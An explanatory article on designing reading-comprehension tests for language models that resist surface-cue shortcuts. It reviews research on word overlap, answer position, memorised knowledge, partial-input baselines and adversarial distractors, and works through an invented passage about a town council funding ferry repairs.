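# Designing reading-comprehension tests that language models cannot pass on surface cues

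## What a shortcut in a reading test is

A reading-comprehension test gives a reader a passage and asks questions about it. Researchers give such tests to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to predict the next word from very large collections of text. The model may have to choose among options, fill a gap in a sentence, copy out the right part of the passage or answer in its own words. Published collections of these questions, called benchmarks, often contain thousands of them, and a model's score is usually the share it answers correctly. That score measures comprehension only if the model has to understand the passage to answer correctly, and several well-known benchmarks turned out not to require this.

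An *item* consists of a passage, a question, the correct answer and, in multiple choice, the wrong options. A *shortcut* is a way to reach the correct answer without the reading or inference the item is meant to test. A *surface cue* is a feature of the wording or layout, such as shared words, position or tone, that can point to an answer without being evidence for it. Most shortcuts rely on surface cues, but a model can also answer from facts learned in training, such as the capital of France, without using the passage.

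A reader can answer one geology question in SQuAD, a benchmark of more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia paragraphs, without knowing what a fault or a key bed is. The question asks what one has to find to tell a normal fault from a thrust fault. One sentence of the passage opens with "Finding the key bed" and continues in almost the same words as the question, so the reader can take a shortcut by matching the wording and copying out the answer. The example comes from *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2022), in which Ho, Meissner and colleagues sort the shortcuts known at the time into four kinds: matching the type of answer (such as choosing the only date in the passage for a "when" question), overlap between texts, statistical bias in the dataset, and the position of the answer. They expect that others remain undiscovered.

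A *cue-only rule* picks answers mechanically from one surface cue. Its accuracy minus chance shows how much the cue reveals about the answers. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, measured this on a benchmark of short arguments. Each item gives a claim and a reason, and the test-taker must choose which of two further statements makes the reason support the claim. Their strongest single rule was to choose the statement containing "not". It applies to the 64% of items where only one of the statements has the word, and it is right on 61% of those, against 50% for chance. Using the rule where it applies and guessing elsewhere would give about 57% accuracy on the whole benchmark.

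Seven points above chance is a small margin, but BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, did much better. Its best score on this benchmark was 77%, three points below untrained people, and it still reached 71% when Niven and Kao hid the claim and the reason. They then added a copy of every item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so that each wording was right as often as it was wrong. BERT's best score fell to 53%. BERT had learned to combine many weak cues, of which "not" was only one, so a test author who tries cue-only rules one at a time and finds each one weak has not shown that the items are free of shortcuts.

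### The ferry passage

The workings are easier to see in a short invented text.

1. An engineer's report praised the Halcyon, a new ferry, as fast, quiet and cheap to run, and urged the town to buy it.
2. The harbour master agreed.
3. In March the council voted money for the vessel named in the report's annex.
4. Passengers had been crossing by bus for a year.
5. The annex, a list of repairs, named one vessel, the old and noisy Petrel.

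The question is which ferry the council voted to fund, and the answer is the Petrel. Sentence 3 links the money to the vessel in the annex, and sentence 5 identifies that vessel.

Other cues in the passage also point to the Halcyon, which is the first ferry mentioned and the one described with kinder adjectives. A reader who follows the story could make a more understandable mistake and conclude that the council bought the Halcyon, because an engineer recommends a purchase, the harbour master agrees and the council votes money. Only the annex rules this out, since sentence 4 says that passengers go by bus, which might happen whether the town is buying a ferry or mending one.

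Some bad rules also give the right answer. Choosing the last ferry in the text gives Petrel, and so does choosing the one with the unflattering description. This is unavoidable with two candidates, because either a rule or its opposite must pick the correct one. A single item therefore cannot defeat every cue-only rule, but a set of items can if each cue points to the correct answer no more often than chance across the set.

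The passage uses three constructions meant to make surface cues insufficient. An *implicit distinction* is a difference the text implies but does not state, here the difference between the ferry the engineer recommended and the ferry due for repair. *Scattered evidence* is evidence in separate parts of a text, here sentences 3 and 5, none of which settles the answer alone. A *misleading intermediate conclusion* is an inference that is plausible from part of the evidence but ruled out by the rest of the text, here that the council paid for the Halcyon. Experiments are needed to determine whether such constructions make a model reason or only lower its score.

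### Why a high score is ambiguous

If a model answers "Petrel", the answer alone doesn't show whether it connected the vote with the annex. It may simply favor whichever name came last.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how much this matters, using everyday questions instead of passages. They started with a puzzle that spread on social media in February 2026, which asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most chatbots answered "walk", even though the car has to be there. A model that answers "drive" may have taken this into account, or it may default to driving as the safe answer to questions of that sort. Li and colleagues therefore call the correct answer "ambiguous evidence", and they resolve the ambiguity by asking again with one fact changed. If the errand is to buy a gift card at the car wash, walking is right, and only a model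 that based its first answer on the need to bring the car will switch.

They wrote 100 such pairs and tested ten models on them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the trials where the hidden requirement applied, choosing correctly every time. But it also chose the cautious action in 18% of trials where the requirement was gone, compared with 10% for human raters, and it ranked fourth when both halves of each pair counted. All ten models scored higher when only the trials with the requirement counted than when both halves did. The ferry item has the same weakness when used alone. Answering "Petrel" doesn't show that a model used the annex unless the model would answer "Halcyon" if the annex named the Halcyon instead.

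Adding more test items of the usual kind does not help reveal a shortcut. Developers normally split one pool of data at random into training and test parts, so a regularity in the training part also appears in the test part. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing once the shapes moved to other corners, because it had learned locations. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that succeed on standard benchmarks and fail under harder conditions, whereas Ho and colleagues define them as correlations in the data. A test author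 can change the data but not the model's rule, which is a reason to look for shortcuts in the items first.

Subtracting a system's score without the text from its score with the text removes part of the ambiguity. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, gives the example of two systems that both score 0.60 with the text. If one scores 0.10 without it and the other 0.50, the text added 0.50 to the first score and 0.10 to the second, a difference that the 0.60 scores alone don't show.

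### The 2018 demonstration

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, did this subtraction for five popular benchmarks whose published results mostly hadn't included it. Their study is now dated because the models were small networks, several generations behind current ones, and each learned from the benchmark's own training examples.

They made two altered versions of each benchmark. In the first, they kept each passage and its answer but assigned the questions at random, so only the passage could help. In the second, they kept the questions but made the passages useless. Where a model had to pick its answer out of the passage, they used gibberish with the candidate answers scattered through it. They then trained standard reading models from scratch on the altered data. The table shows some of the results as percentages of correct answers, except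 in the SQuAD row, which uses F1, a score that gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one.

| Benchmark | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, task 2 (stories built from templates) | 100 | 17 | 86 |
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Who-did-What (news) | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
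| CNN (news, with names disguised) | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

On another bAbI task, a model scored 91% when given only the question, against 93% with the complete item. The Children's Book Test supplies 20 sentences of story before each gap, yet one model did about as well on most answer categories with only the last sentence. CNN and SQuAD were much harder to answer from partial input, and Kaushik and Lipton thought both were well made.

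Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The model that filled in verbs better without the story was a weak reader. A stronger model, which produced the row for missing names, scored 24 points higher with the story than without it. Retraining on spoiled data shows which shortcuts a dataset allows, but a model trained on complete items may not use them. SQuAD's good result is also limited evidence, because its answers are stretches of the passage and a model without the passage has little basis for an answer. The key-bed question, also from SQuAD, can be answered by matching words that the question and the passage share. A partial-input test cannot detect this shortcut because it withholds one or the other.

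### How models come to use cues

Fine-tuned models, which are trained on a dataset's own examples, learn whatever regularities those examples contain. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* with pairs of easy and hard items. One item asks when Luther graduated. In the easy version, the passage has a single date, 1506, so the word "when" is enough to find it. The hard version also mentions 1501, the year he entered university, so the model has to recognise that receiving a master's degree is graduating. A simple reading model trained only on hard versions scored 69% F1 on hard test questions. When easy versions made up 90% of the training data, it scored 55%. BERT also learned the easy versions faster, reaching 90% on its training questions after 250 steps, compared with 350 for the hard ones. A model that learns the shortcut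 early and can use it on most of the training data has few errors left to correct. Models can also learn several shortcuts at once. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022), models whose training items could all be answered by any of three shortcuts (position, word matching and answer type) learned a mixture of them.

A prompted model receives its task in words, sometimes with a few worked examples, and is not trained further. Most people now use language models this way. Such a model has not learned the quirks of the test's examples through training, but it brings tendencies from its general training. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) separates "instinctive" shortcuts, such as a preference for common words or for answer options in a certain position, from "acquired" ones, which a model picks up from the worked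 examples in the prompt. Only instinctive shortcuts matter for a test without worked examples.

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found that a model may answer "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", apparently because the sentence has the grammatical pattern of a geography question. To investigate the cause, they trained models on facts in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. Accuracy was above 90% when a fact appeared in its usual pattern, but between 40% and 51% when it appeared in a pattern from another area. More familiar cues, such as negation, can also mislead prompted models. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested whether models could judge if one sentence follows from another. The accuracy of GPT-4, then a leading model, fell by 15 to 35% on items designed around misleading negation.

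It is less clear how far this still holds for the strongest models. Song and colleagues concluded in 2024 that larger models were no less prone to shortcuts than smaller ones, and sometimes more so. In 2026, Li and colleagues tested whether ten models changed their answers when the facts changed. The best, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did about as well as the human raters, and the other nine did worse. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, still describes models as often answering from a familiar association without working out the intermediate step.

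General training also supplies facts that let models answer some questions without reading the passage. In *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of long documents in several languages, average accuracy was 0.73 with the document and 0.31 without it. Models could give the target year for a United Nations malaria goal from memory, but not the number of obstacles that a particular document listed. Familiarity with a text may help even when the model cannot answer from memory. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) used Wikipedia passages that editors had since revised. They kept only questions whose answers survived the revision and that the model could not answer without the passage. On yes-or-no questions, one model's accuracy fell from 71% on the passages most similar to the version in its training data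 to 12.5% on the least similar. People showed no consistent decline. All the models were small, with at most 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the drop may differ in size for stronger models.

Xia's results suggest that synthetic passages can prevent models from answering from memory. On questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark based on Wikipedia, three mid-sized models scored between 0.24 and 0.30 F1 without any evidence and between 0.67 and 0.73 with the full text. On synthetic passages made for the experiment, the same models scored at most 0.008 without evidence. A passage about an invented ferry works the same way, because no model can have learned elsewhere what the council did in March.

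## Deciding what a question must require, and choosing the text

Whether a way of reaching the answer is a shortcut depends on what the designer wanted the reader to do. So before writing the question, the designer lists the facts that a correct answer must depend on and the inferences that connect them. For the ferry item, the list contains only the facts in sentences 3 and 5 and the inference that connects them. The list shows how little of the passage the item covers, since a reader can answer it without noticing the harbour master or the bus.

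Writing the list exposes questions that need knowledge from outside the passage. *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive* (Gardner, Berant and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of asking for the population of a country that a passage mentions without giving its population. A model that gets this wrong may still have understood the passage.

Published tests are often vague about what their questions must require. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 78% defined the ability they claimed to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Most also described a mixture of several abilities, and the paper recommends measuring each one separately. A reading test could, for example, score questions about the order of events separately from questions about motives.

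### Why hard questions are not enough

*To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues, 2020) argues that difficulty is a poor guide to what a reading test should cover, although writing harder questions is the usual response when models do well. The paper compares choosing questions by difficulty to training as a sprinter by doing whichever gym exercises look hard. A reading test is supposed to predict whether a system will be useful, for instance in comparing a client's story with the law, and that depends on which information the system can take from a text. Question writers who are free to ask anything tend to ask about what interests them, and they seldom ask about things that are obvious to a human reader, even though a machine may miss them.

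Dunietz and colleagues call it "immaterial" whether a reader needs no inference steps or seven to reach a fact. That seems too strong for a designer who wants to test reasoning, because the number of steps is part of what such a test measures. But the designer still has to decide which facts are worth inferring.

For stories, they propose a minimum based on research into what human readers keep track of:

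- where people and things are, and where events happen;
- what happens, in what order, and how long each state of affairs lasts;
- how events and conditions cause other events;
- how characters' beliefs, desires and emotions lead to their actions.

An annotator writes out the answers for a particular story in what Dunietz and colleagues call a "record of understanding". In their example, a dog called Rover runs out into the rain, barks and runs back in. The record of his motive includes the facts that it is raining, that things indoors stay dry and that most dogs would rather not get wet. They treat every "why" question as a contrast (why did Rover run inside rather than stay where he was?), which helps settle what belongs in the answer. The ferry passage gives no reason why the council funded the Petrel rather than the Halcyon, although this seems a natural question to ask. A designer who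 tries to write the record will notice the gap before marking a model wrong on that question.

They tried the method on two stories from RACE, a collection of English exams for Chinese school students. From the records they wrote 201 multiple-choice questions, with each group asking for the same information in different words. XLNet, a language model from 2019, had scored about 82% on RACE's own questions. It got 37% of the new ones right, compared with 15% for guessing and 96% for two human test-takers. When every question in a group had to be right, XLNet fell to 20% and the people to 93%. XLNet is long out of date, and the question writers had deliberately filled the wrong options with wording from the passage, so better-chosen content may explain only part of its low score. Any test can ask for the same information more than once and require every answer to be right, which lowered the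 model's score by 17 points here and the people's by 3.

### Rating an item on two scales

A test-taker may still be able to find a fact on the designer's list from the wording alone. In *Machine reading*, Dunietz describes this using three levels from the psychology of reading: the words, the statements they express, and a "situation model" that connects those statements to each other and to what the reader already knows. Questions that seem to need a situation model sometimes need only the words.

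Hwang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?*, offer two scales that an author can apply to a single item. Both assume that the item asks whether a statement about the passage is true. *Evidence scope* is the amount of text the reader needs in order to decide: one sentence, several sentences, or "insufficient" if the passage does not settle the matter. *Transformation level* is the distance between the wording of the statement and the wording of its evidence. It has five steps:

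1. word matching (the same content words in the same order);
2. transformed word matching (the same words in a different order);
3. paraphrasing (different words in the same order);
4. transformed paraphrasing (different words in a different order);
5. inference (no rewording of the passage produces the statement).

When the evidence covers several sentences, Hwang and colleagues ignore word order and use only word matching, paraphrasing and inference. The table applies their definitions to some statements about the ferry passage.

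| Statement | Evidence scope | Transformation level |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's report praised the Halcyon. | One sentence (1) | Word matching |
| Travellers had been going across by coach for twelve months. | One sentence (4) | Paraphrasing |
| The council voted to fund the Petrel. | Several sentences (3 and 5) | Inference |
| The Halcyon cost more than the council could afford. | Insufficient | Not applicable |

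Rating the Petrel statement as inference is debatable. No sentence says that the council funded the Petrel, so the reader has to work out that sentences 3 and 5 are about the same vessel. But Hwang and colleagues do not count finding what a pronoun refers to as a transformation, so a rater who treated "the vessel named in the report's annex" like a pronoun would call the item paraphrasing. The item therefore mostly requires the reader to find and join two sentences. Asking whether the town is getting a new ferry would require more inference, because the reader would have to work out the answer from the words "repairs" and "old".

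Rating items by hand is slow, so Hwang and colleagues tested whether models could do it. Three experts labelled 776 statements from school and college exams, and eight models, including GPT-4o, tried to reproduce the labels. On evidence scope, the best model scored 74.8 F1, against 87.0 for the experts. On the three-step transformation scale, the best model scored 82.0, against 84.9 for the experts. F1 is averaged over the categories, so rare ones count as much as common ones. The comparison favors the experts somewhat, because their majority votes largely determined the correct labels.

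When the models made mistakes, they tended to name too few evidence sentences, often just one. In one story, a character called Sadness says she needs to be by herself, and GPT-4o counted that line as the only evidence that Sadness wanted to stay alone. The experts also counted the line before it, which identifies the speaker. An author who relied on such a model to check evidence scope would discard some items that need two sentences. Newer models may be better at this, although extended reasoning did not help the one model Hwang and colleagues tried it on.

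The scales work well for questions about factual details but not for questions about a text's main idea or its author's intent. They also don't fully measure difficulty. Hwang and colleagues point out that a one-sentence paraphrase can be harder than a multi-sentence inference if its passage is more complex.

### Which texts to use

Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, found little sign that a demanding test needs demanding passages, though they had expected to. They paid crowdworkers to write 4,340 multiple-choice questions about passages from seven sources, ranging from children's stories to graduate admission exams. They measured difficulty as human accuracy minus the average accuracy of eight models, so a difficult question is one that people get right and models get wrong.

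Difficulty, measured as the gap between people and models, had a correlation of 0.01 with passage length and -0.08 with reading grade level. The second correlation is statistically significant but very small, and contrary to expectation, questions on harder passages had slightly smaller gaps. Sugawara and colleagues suggest that people may make more mistakes on complex passages. The source of the passage mattered a little, also in an unexpected way. Among questions on which people agreed about the answer, the gap was widest for children's stories (21 points) and narrowest for articles from the magazine *Slate* (11). The models dated from around 2020 and the passages were excerpts, so these results may not hold for current models or whole books.

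The source of a passage did influence the kind of question people wrote. They wrote more questions about logic for technical passages, more about place and time for stories, and more about the author's attitude for opinionated writing. The designer's list of what the questions must require is therefore a better basis for choosing a text than a readability score. For example, a simple story is enough for a test about motives and the order of events.

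### Keeping the answer out of the model's memory

Even a suitable text is no use if the model can answer questions about it from its training data. Designers have tried new, obscure and invented texts, as well as real texts with the facts changed, but each has drawbacks.

New texts protect a test only for a while. In *Priced Guidance* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 received the titles of 849 popular AI papers and had to describe each paper's problem, method and findings. A second model scored the descriptions from 0 to 100. The average fell from 87.9 for papers from November 2025 to 52.6 for papers from December. A test for this model would need texts from after that drop, and a test for its successor would need later ones. *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports that newer models have now largely mastered the public part of NoCha, an earlier benchmark that relied on recently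 published books. Unpublished texts protect a test for longer, until someone publishes the test.

Yu and colleagues kept well-known books but asked new questions about them. Each of their 795 items gives an invented backstory for a character, and the model must judge whether it fits the novel. A model can't have memorised the answers, but it can remember the novel, and the results suggest that this matters. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 65.1 F1 without any of the book's text and 60.7 with retrieved extracts, while people scored 81.7 on a subset. The task may well test reasoning about a novel, but a model can attempt it without being given the text.

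Obscure texts keep the natural wording of real documents, but a model may still have seen them or be able to guess what they contain. *WildTrace* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used incident reports and lesser-known fiction, and a check that withheld the document still rejected 38% of items at validation.

Invented texts avoid the problem most directly, as Xia's near-zero scores without evidence showed. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, explain why invented texts are also better than texts that contradict what a model learned in training. They wrote 50 simple items in three versions. One stated a fact (Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights), one changed it (she fought for immigrants' rights) and one replaced her with an imaginary people, the Zogloxians. All the models scored almost perfectly on the true and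 imaginary versions. On the changed version, GPT-3.5 fell below 70% F1, and so did GPT-4 with one of two prompts. Most of the errors were refusals to answer, so the models had probably detected the conflict rather than misunderstood the sentence.

A conflict between the text and what a model already knows can also raise scores. Basmov and colleagues made the sentences hypothetical ("if she had...", "she might have..."), so the right response was that the text did not answer the question. Most models then did better on the false versions than on the imaginary ones, apparently because the conflict made them more likely to refuse to answer.

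*PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) generates a new set of documents and questions for every evaluation, which makes leaks much less of a concern. But invented texts can be thin and artificial. Dunietz and colleagues found the computer-generated stories in bAbI "unrealistically simple", and any generator carries that risk. Models can also still use general expectations to answer questions about an invented text. A model can't recall the Halcyon from training, but it may still guess that a council will buy what an engineer recommends.

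### Two tests built on false texts

AUTO-LOCKE is an extreme case of a text that contradicts common belief. Søgaard (2021), in *Locke's Holiday*, began with 20 short handwritten items such as "Washington is a number. Boston is a city. What is Washington?" Three people answered every item correctly. Søgaard then generated 11,699 more items by replacing the main words in the originals with others from a dictionary database. Four reading systems of the time gave exactly the right answer to between 10% and 30% of the generated items. The same systems had published scores between 59% and 87% on SQuAD 2.0.

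Søgaard attributes most of the failure to belief. Tempting wrong answers explain a small part of it at most. The template filled the remaining slots with words similar to the subject, but replacing those with random words raised one system's score on one template only from 15% to 21%. The strangeness of the items is harder to rule out as a cause. One generated item states that "dyspnea is the best friend of a goosefoot", and a system could get that item wrong without holding any belief about goosefoots. The human scores don't settle this, because people answered only the 20 originals. The systems also predate today's prompted models, so the figures are better evidence about the design than about what models can now do.

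*CofCA* uses longer and more ordinary texts. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had a language model replace names and other key phrases in 300 Wikipedia passages, then translated the passages into Chinese and back to change the wording. People checked the results. Each passage has three questions, which need two, three and four hops (steps from one piece of evidence to the next). GPT-4 scored 82.3 F1 on ordinary questions from HotpotQA and 62.8 on CofCA's two-hop questions.

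That gap of almost 20 points overstates the effect of memory, because the two sets contain different passages and questions. For a closer comparison, Wu, Yang and colleagues put another 300 HotpotQA passages through the same process. GPT-4 scored 78.6 on the originals, 70.5 after the replacements and 67.3 after the translation. Its score therefore fell about 8 points when the facts changed and another 3 when the wording changed. The 8-point drop may have occurred because GPT-4's memory no longer helped, or because its memory led it towards the old answer, as in the Wollstonecraft items. Some rewritten items may also be faulty, since an automatic check flagged 6 to 8% of the answers as not following from their passages.

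False texts are right for testing whether a model follows a document that contradicts what it has learned, but texts about invented people and places are usually better for testing comprehension alone.

### Multiple choice or open answers

Multiple choice is easy to score, but it gives the model help that a reader would not normally have. A model that knows the answer to a share *p* of the items and guesses blindly among *k* options on the rest will score *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k* on average. With four options, a score of 70% would mean it knew 60% of the answers. This estimate is too high if the options contain clues. A designer can check for clues by showing the model only the options. Wrong options can be useful if the author grades them so that each reveals a different misreading.

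Gardner and colleagues argue that most shortcuts depend on having a small set of possible answers. They include tests in which the model copies its answer from the passage, since these amount to multiple choice with about a hundred options, or far fewer if only some are the right type. The ferry question, "Which ferry did the council vote to fund?", has the same weakness in any format because the passage names two ferries. "What will the council's money pay for?" is harder to guess, and the answer should mention repairs as well as the Petrel.

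Open-ended questions avoid the risk of lucky guesses, but their answers may be graded incorrectly. Bean and colleagues found that 81% of benchmarks used exact matching, which accepts only the expected wording, for at least part of their scoring. Wu, Yang and colleagues note that exact matching would reject "Messi" if the expected answer were "Lionel Messi". On CofCA's two-hop questions, GPT-4 scored 53.1 by exact match, 57.6 when another model judged the answers and 62.8 by F1. Changing the scoring method therefore moved the score by almost as much as changing the facts and wording did in the closer comparison.

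Grading errors matter even more when a test checks individual steps. CofCA turns the designer's list directly into a test by including a sub-question for each hop. On two-hop items, GPT-4 answered the main question and both sub-questions correctly 36.3% of the time, and got the main question right but at least one sub-question wrong another 8% of the time. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 13.3% and 17.7%. Some of these cases of a right answer with a wrong sub-answer may be real shortcuts, but answers were graded by exact matching, so others may be correct sub-answers marked wrong for their wording.

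A rubric, which lists the points an answer must contain, handles differences in wording better and allows partial credit. Chen and colleagues write one for each item and have three models that are not taking the test grade the answers. One question asks for a comparison of two misunderstandings in a novel. An answer that worked out what happened in only one of them scored 45.7 out of 100, while an answer that explained both and how they differed scored 96.7. Dunietz and colleagues suggest building the rubric from several annotators' records and giving more weight to facts that more annotators mention.

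Rubrics can fail too. Human graders are expensive and disagree about which answers are convincing, and a model grader's scores need to be checked against human scores on a sample of answers. A rubric may also reward details the question didn't ask for. If the ferry rubric gives a point for mentioning the annex, the question should ask for the evidence as well as the answer. Otherwise, a model that replies "repairs to the Petrel" will lose a point for being brief.

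## Removing word overlap between question and evidence

Shared wording is the easiest surface cue to measure. A system that only matches words counts how many of the question's words occur in each sentence of the passage, picks the sentence with the highest count and copies a phrase of the right type. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from SQuAD. The question asks when hackers got into the Sony Pictures e-mail system. One sentence of the passage mentions Sony Pictures, hackers and e-mails, and contains the only date, November 2014.

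*Lexical overlap* is the share of a question's words that also occur in the passage, or in one sentence of it. The usual measure is ROUGE-1 precision, which comes from research on automatic summaries:

ROUGE-1 precision = (question words that also occur in the evidence) ÷ (all words in the question)

The "1" means the measure compares single words, not pairs or longer runs. The table compares the eight-word ferry question, "Which ferry did the council vote to fund?", with each sentence of the passage. The last column leaves out function words such as "the" and treats "vote" and "voted" as the same word, as Sugawara and colleagues did in their count.

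| Sentence | Shared words | ROUGE-1 precision | Content words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the report praises the Halcyon) | ferry, the, to | 3/8 = 0.375 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 (the harbour master agrees) | the | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0 |
| 3 (the council votes the money) | the, council | 2/8 = 0.25 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| 4 (passengers go by bus) | none | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (the annex names the Petrel) | the | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0 |

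Counting all shared words leads to sentence 1 and the wrong ferry, and counting only content words leads to sentence 3, which names no ferry. A system can still find the answer by matching words twice. Three of the eight content words in sentence 3 ("vessel", "named" and "annex") also appear in sentence 5, while only "report" appears in sentence 1. A system that goes from the question to sentence 3, and then to the sentence that best matches it, reaches the Petrel without knowing what an annex is.

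The author could remove this shortcut by rewriting sentence 5 as "The pages attached to the engineer's study listed repairs to one boat, the old and noisy Petrel." The new sentence shares no content word with sentence 3. When an item depends on several sentences, the overlap between those sentences matters as much as their overlap with the question.

### What the early benchmarks gave away

Sugawara and colleagues counted how often the answer lay in the sentence most similar to the question. In SQuAD, it did for 76% of questions, although the passages averaged about five sentences. The figure was 46% in NewsQA, whose news articles are about 30 sentences long, and 4% in QAngaroo, whose questions require the reader to chain facts from several articles. The reading model they tested scored 80.6 F1 on SQuAD questions whose answer was in the most similar sentence and 66.4 on the others. On RACE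 and two other multiple-choice benchmarks, the difference was small or reversed.

They also tested what questions require without these shortcuts. They called a question hard if the model could not answer it from its first two words and the answer was not in the sentence most similar to the question. They then labelled 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each benchmark by hand. In SQuAD, word matching was enough for 59% of the valid easy questions and 22% of the valid hard ones. The hard questions needed outside knowledge more often than the easy ones (48% against 23%), but they needed more than one sentence less often (17% against 23%).

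These samples are small, and in most of the other benchmarks the hard questions needed several sentences more often than the easy ones. Still, the SQuAD figures suggest that removing overlap may produce questions that test general knowledge instead of closer reading. Sugawara and colleagues also advise against simply deleting the easy questions, because the remaining ones may contain new biases.

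In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) left the evidence unchanged and added a sentence that repeats words from the question. Their method, AddSent, turns the question into a statement about something different, gives it a false answer and appends it to the passage. The added sentence is a *distractor*, which is a wrong option or added text meant to attract a reader who has not understood. The model that Sugawara and colleagues used scored 77.2 F1 on SQuAD and 50.4 on AddSent. They then selected the AddSent questions whose answer was in the sentence most similar to the question, and deleted the rest of the passage. The score on those questions rose from 58.2 to 81.1, so the added sentences had probably caused most of the loss.

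People lost 13.1 points on AddSent, but the scoring exaggerates how often the distractors fooled them. AddSent makes up to five versions of each item and counts only the worst result, and among five groups of people at least one is likely to make a mistake. On AddOneSent, which tests only one distractor per item, people lost 3.4 points. A test author who tries several distractors on each item and keeps the most damaging one should expect the drop in human scores to be inflated in the same way.

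Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, applied the idea to HotpotQA, whose questions are supposed to need two Wikipedia articles. One question asks what the football statistics body IFFHS voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. The reader should find out that the father is Peter Schmeichel and then look up his award. But only one article mentions a 1992 vote by the IFFHS, so a search for those words finds the answer without the father. Jiang and Bansal found this kind of shortcut in 26 of 50 sampled questions that link two articles. Their method, AddDoc, removes it as follows:

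1. Copy the article that contains the answer.
2. Replace the answer with a similar one ("World's Best Goalkeeper" becomes "World's Best Defender").
3. Replace the name that connects the two articles, so that the copy is about someone else.
4. Add another document that mentions the new name, because otherwise a model could recognise the fake as the article whose title occurs nowhere else.

Two articles now match the wording of the question, and only the family link shows which one is relevant. A strong 2019 model gave exactly the right answer to 42.3% of the original items and 26.7% of the altered ones. In 96% of the cases where the added articles turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer included text from an added article. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 altered items by hand and found none in which the fake answer contradicted the real one.

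AddDoc cannot fix a question whose evidence is all in one place. For example, a HotpotQA question about who produced Jennifer Kent's first film as a director can be answered from a single sentence, which describes *The Babadook* as that film and names its producers. Any added text that misled a careful reader here would also make the item contradictory.

### NoLiMa

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy et al., 2025) removes nearly all the word overlap between question and evidence. It adapts the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which an evaluator hides one sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text (the haystack) and asks about it. ROUGE-1 precision between question and needle, a measure of word overlap, is 0.069 in NoLiMa, compared with 0.905 in the standard test, where a simple text search would find the needle.

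In NoLiMa, the question and needle are connected by an association. One needle reads "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The two sentences share only the word "to", and the reader has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. In a harder version, the question is about the state of Saxony, which adds a step of reasoning. Other needles rely on common sense, for example that a vegan does not eat fish.

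The haystacks are extracts from books and needed cleaning. A mention of Dresden would distract a model that matches words, and a character who travels through Saxony would be a second correct answer. Modarressi and colleagues therefore searched for words similar to the question's keywords and removed the sentences that contained them. They also had a language model check the text against each question, piece by piece, and manually reviewed anything it flagged as a possible answer.

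The benchmark has 58 question-needle pairs. Each needle appears at 26 depths in each of five haystacks, so there are 7,540 trials per text length but only 58 different items. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. Lengths are in tokens, the word fragments that models process. 32,000 tokens are roughly 24,000 English words.

| Model | Up to 1,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 |
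|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 89.2 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0 | 87.5 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 72.1 | 42.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6 | 63.9 | 48.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6 | 61.7 | 29.8 |

Ten of the 12 models in the original comparison fell below half their short-text score at 32,000 tokens, although their developers advertised support for at least 128,000.

When Modarressi and colleagues restored the shared words by asking directly who lives next to the Semper Opera House, Llama 3.3 70B stayed close to perfect at 32,000 tokens, so text length alone had not caused its failures. Scores also rose sharply when they kept the indirect question but listed several characters' names as options. The model still had to connect the opera house with the place in the question, but it now had the name "Yuki" to search for. Multiple-choice options can therefore restore the overlap that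 the test writer removed from the question.

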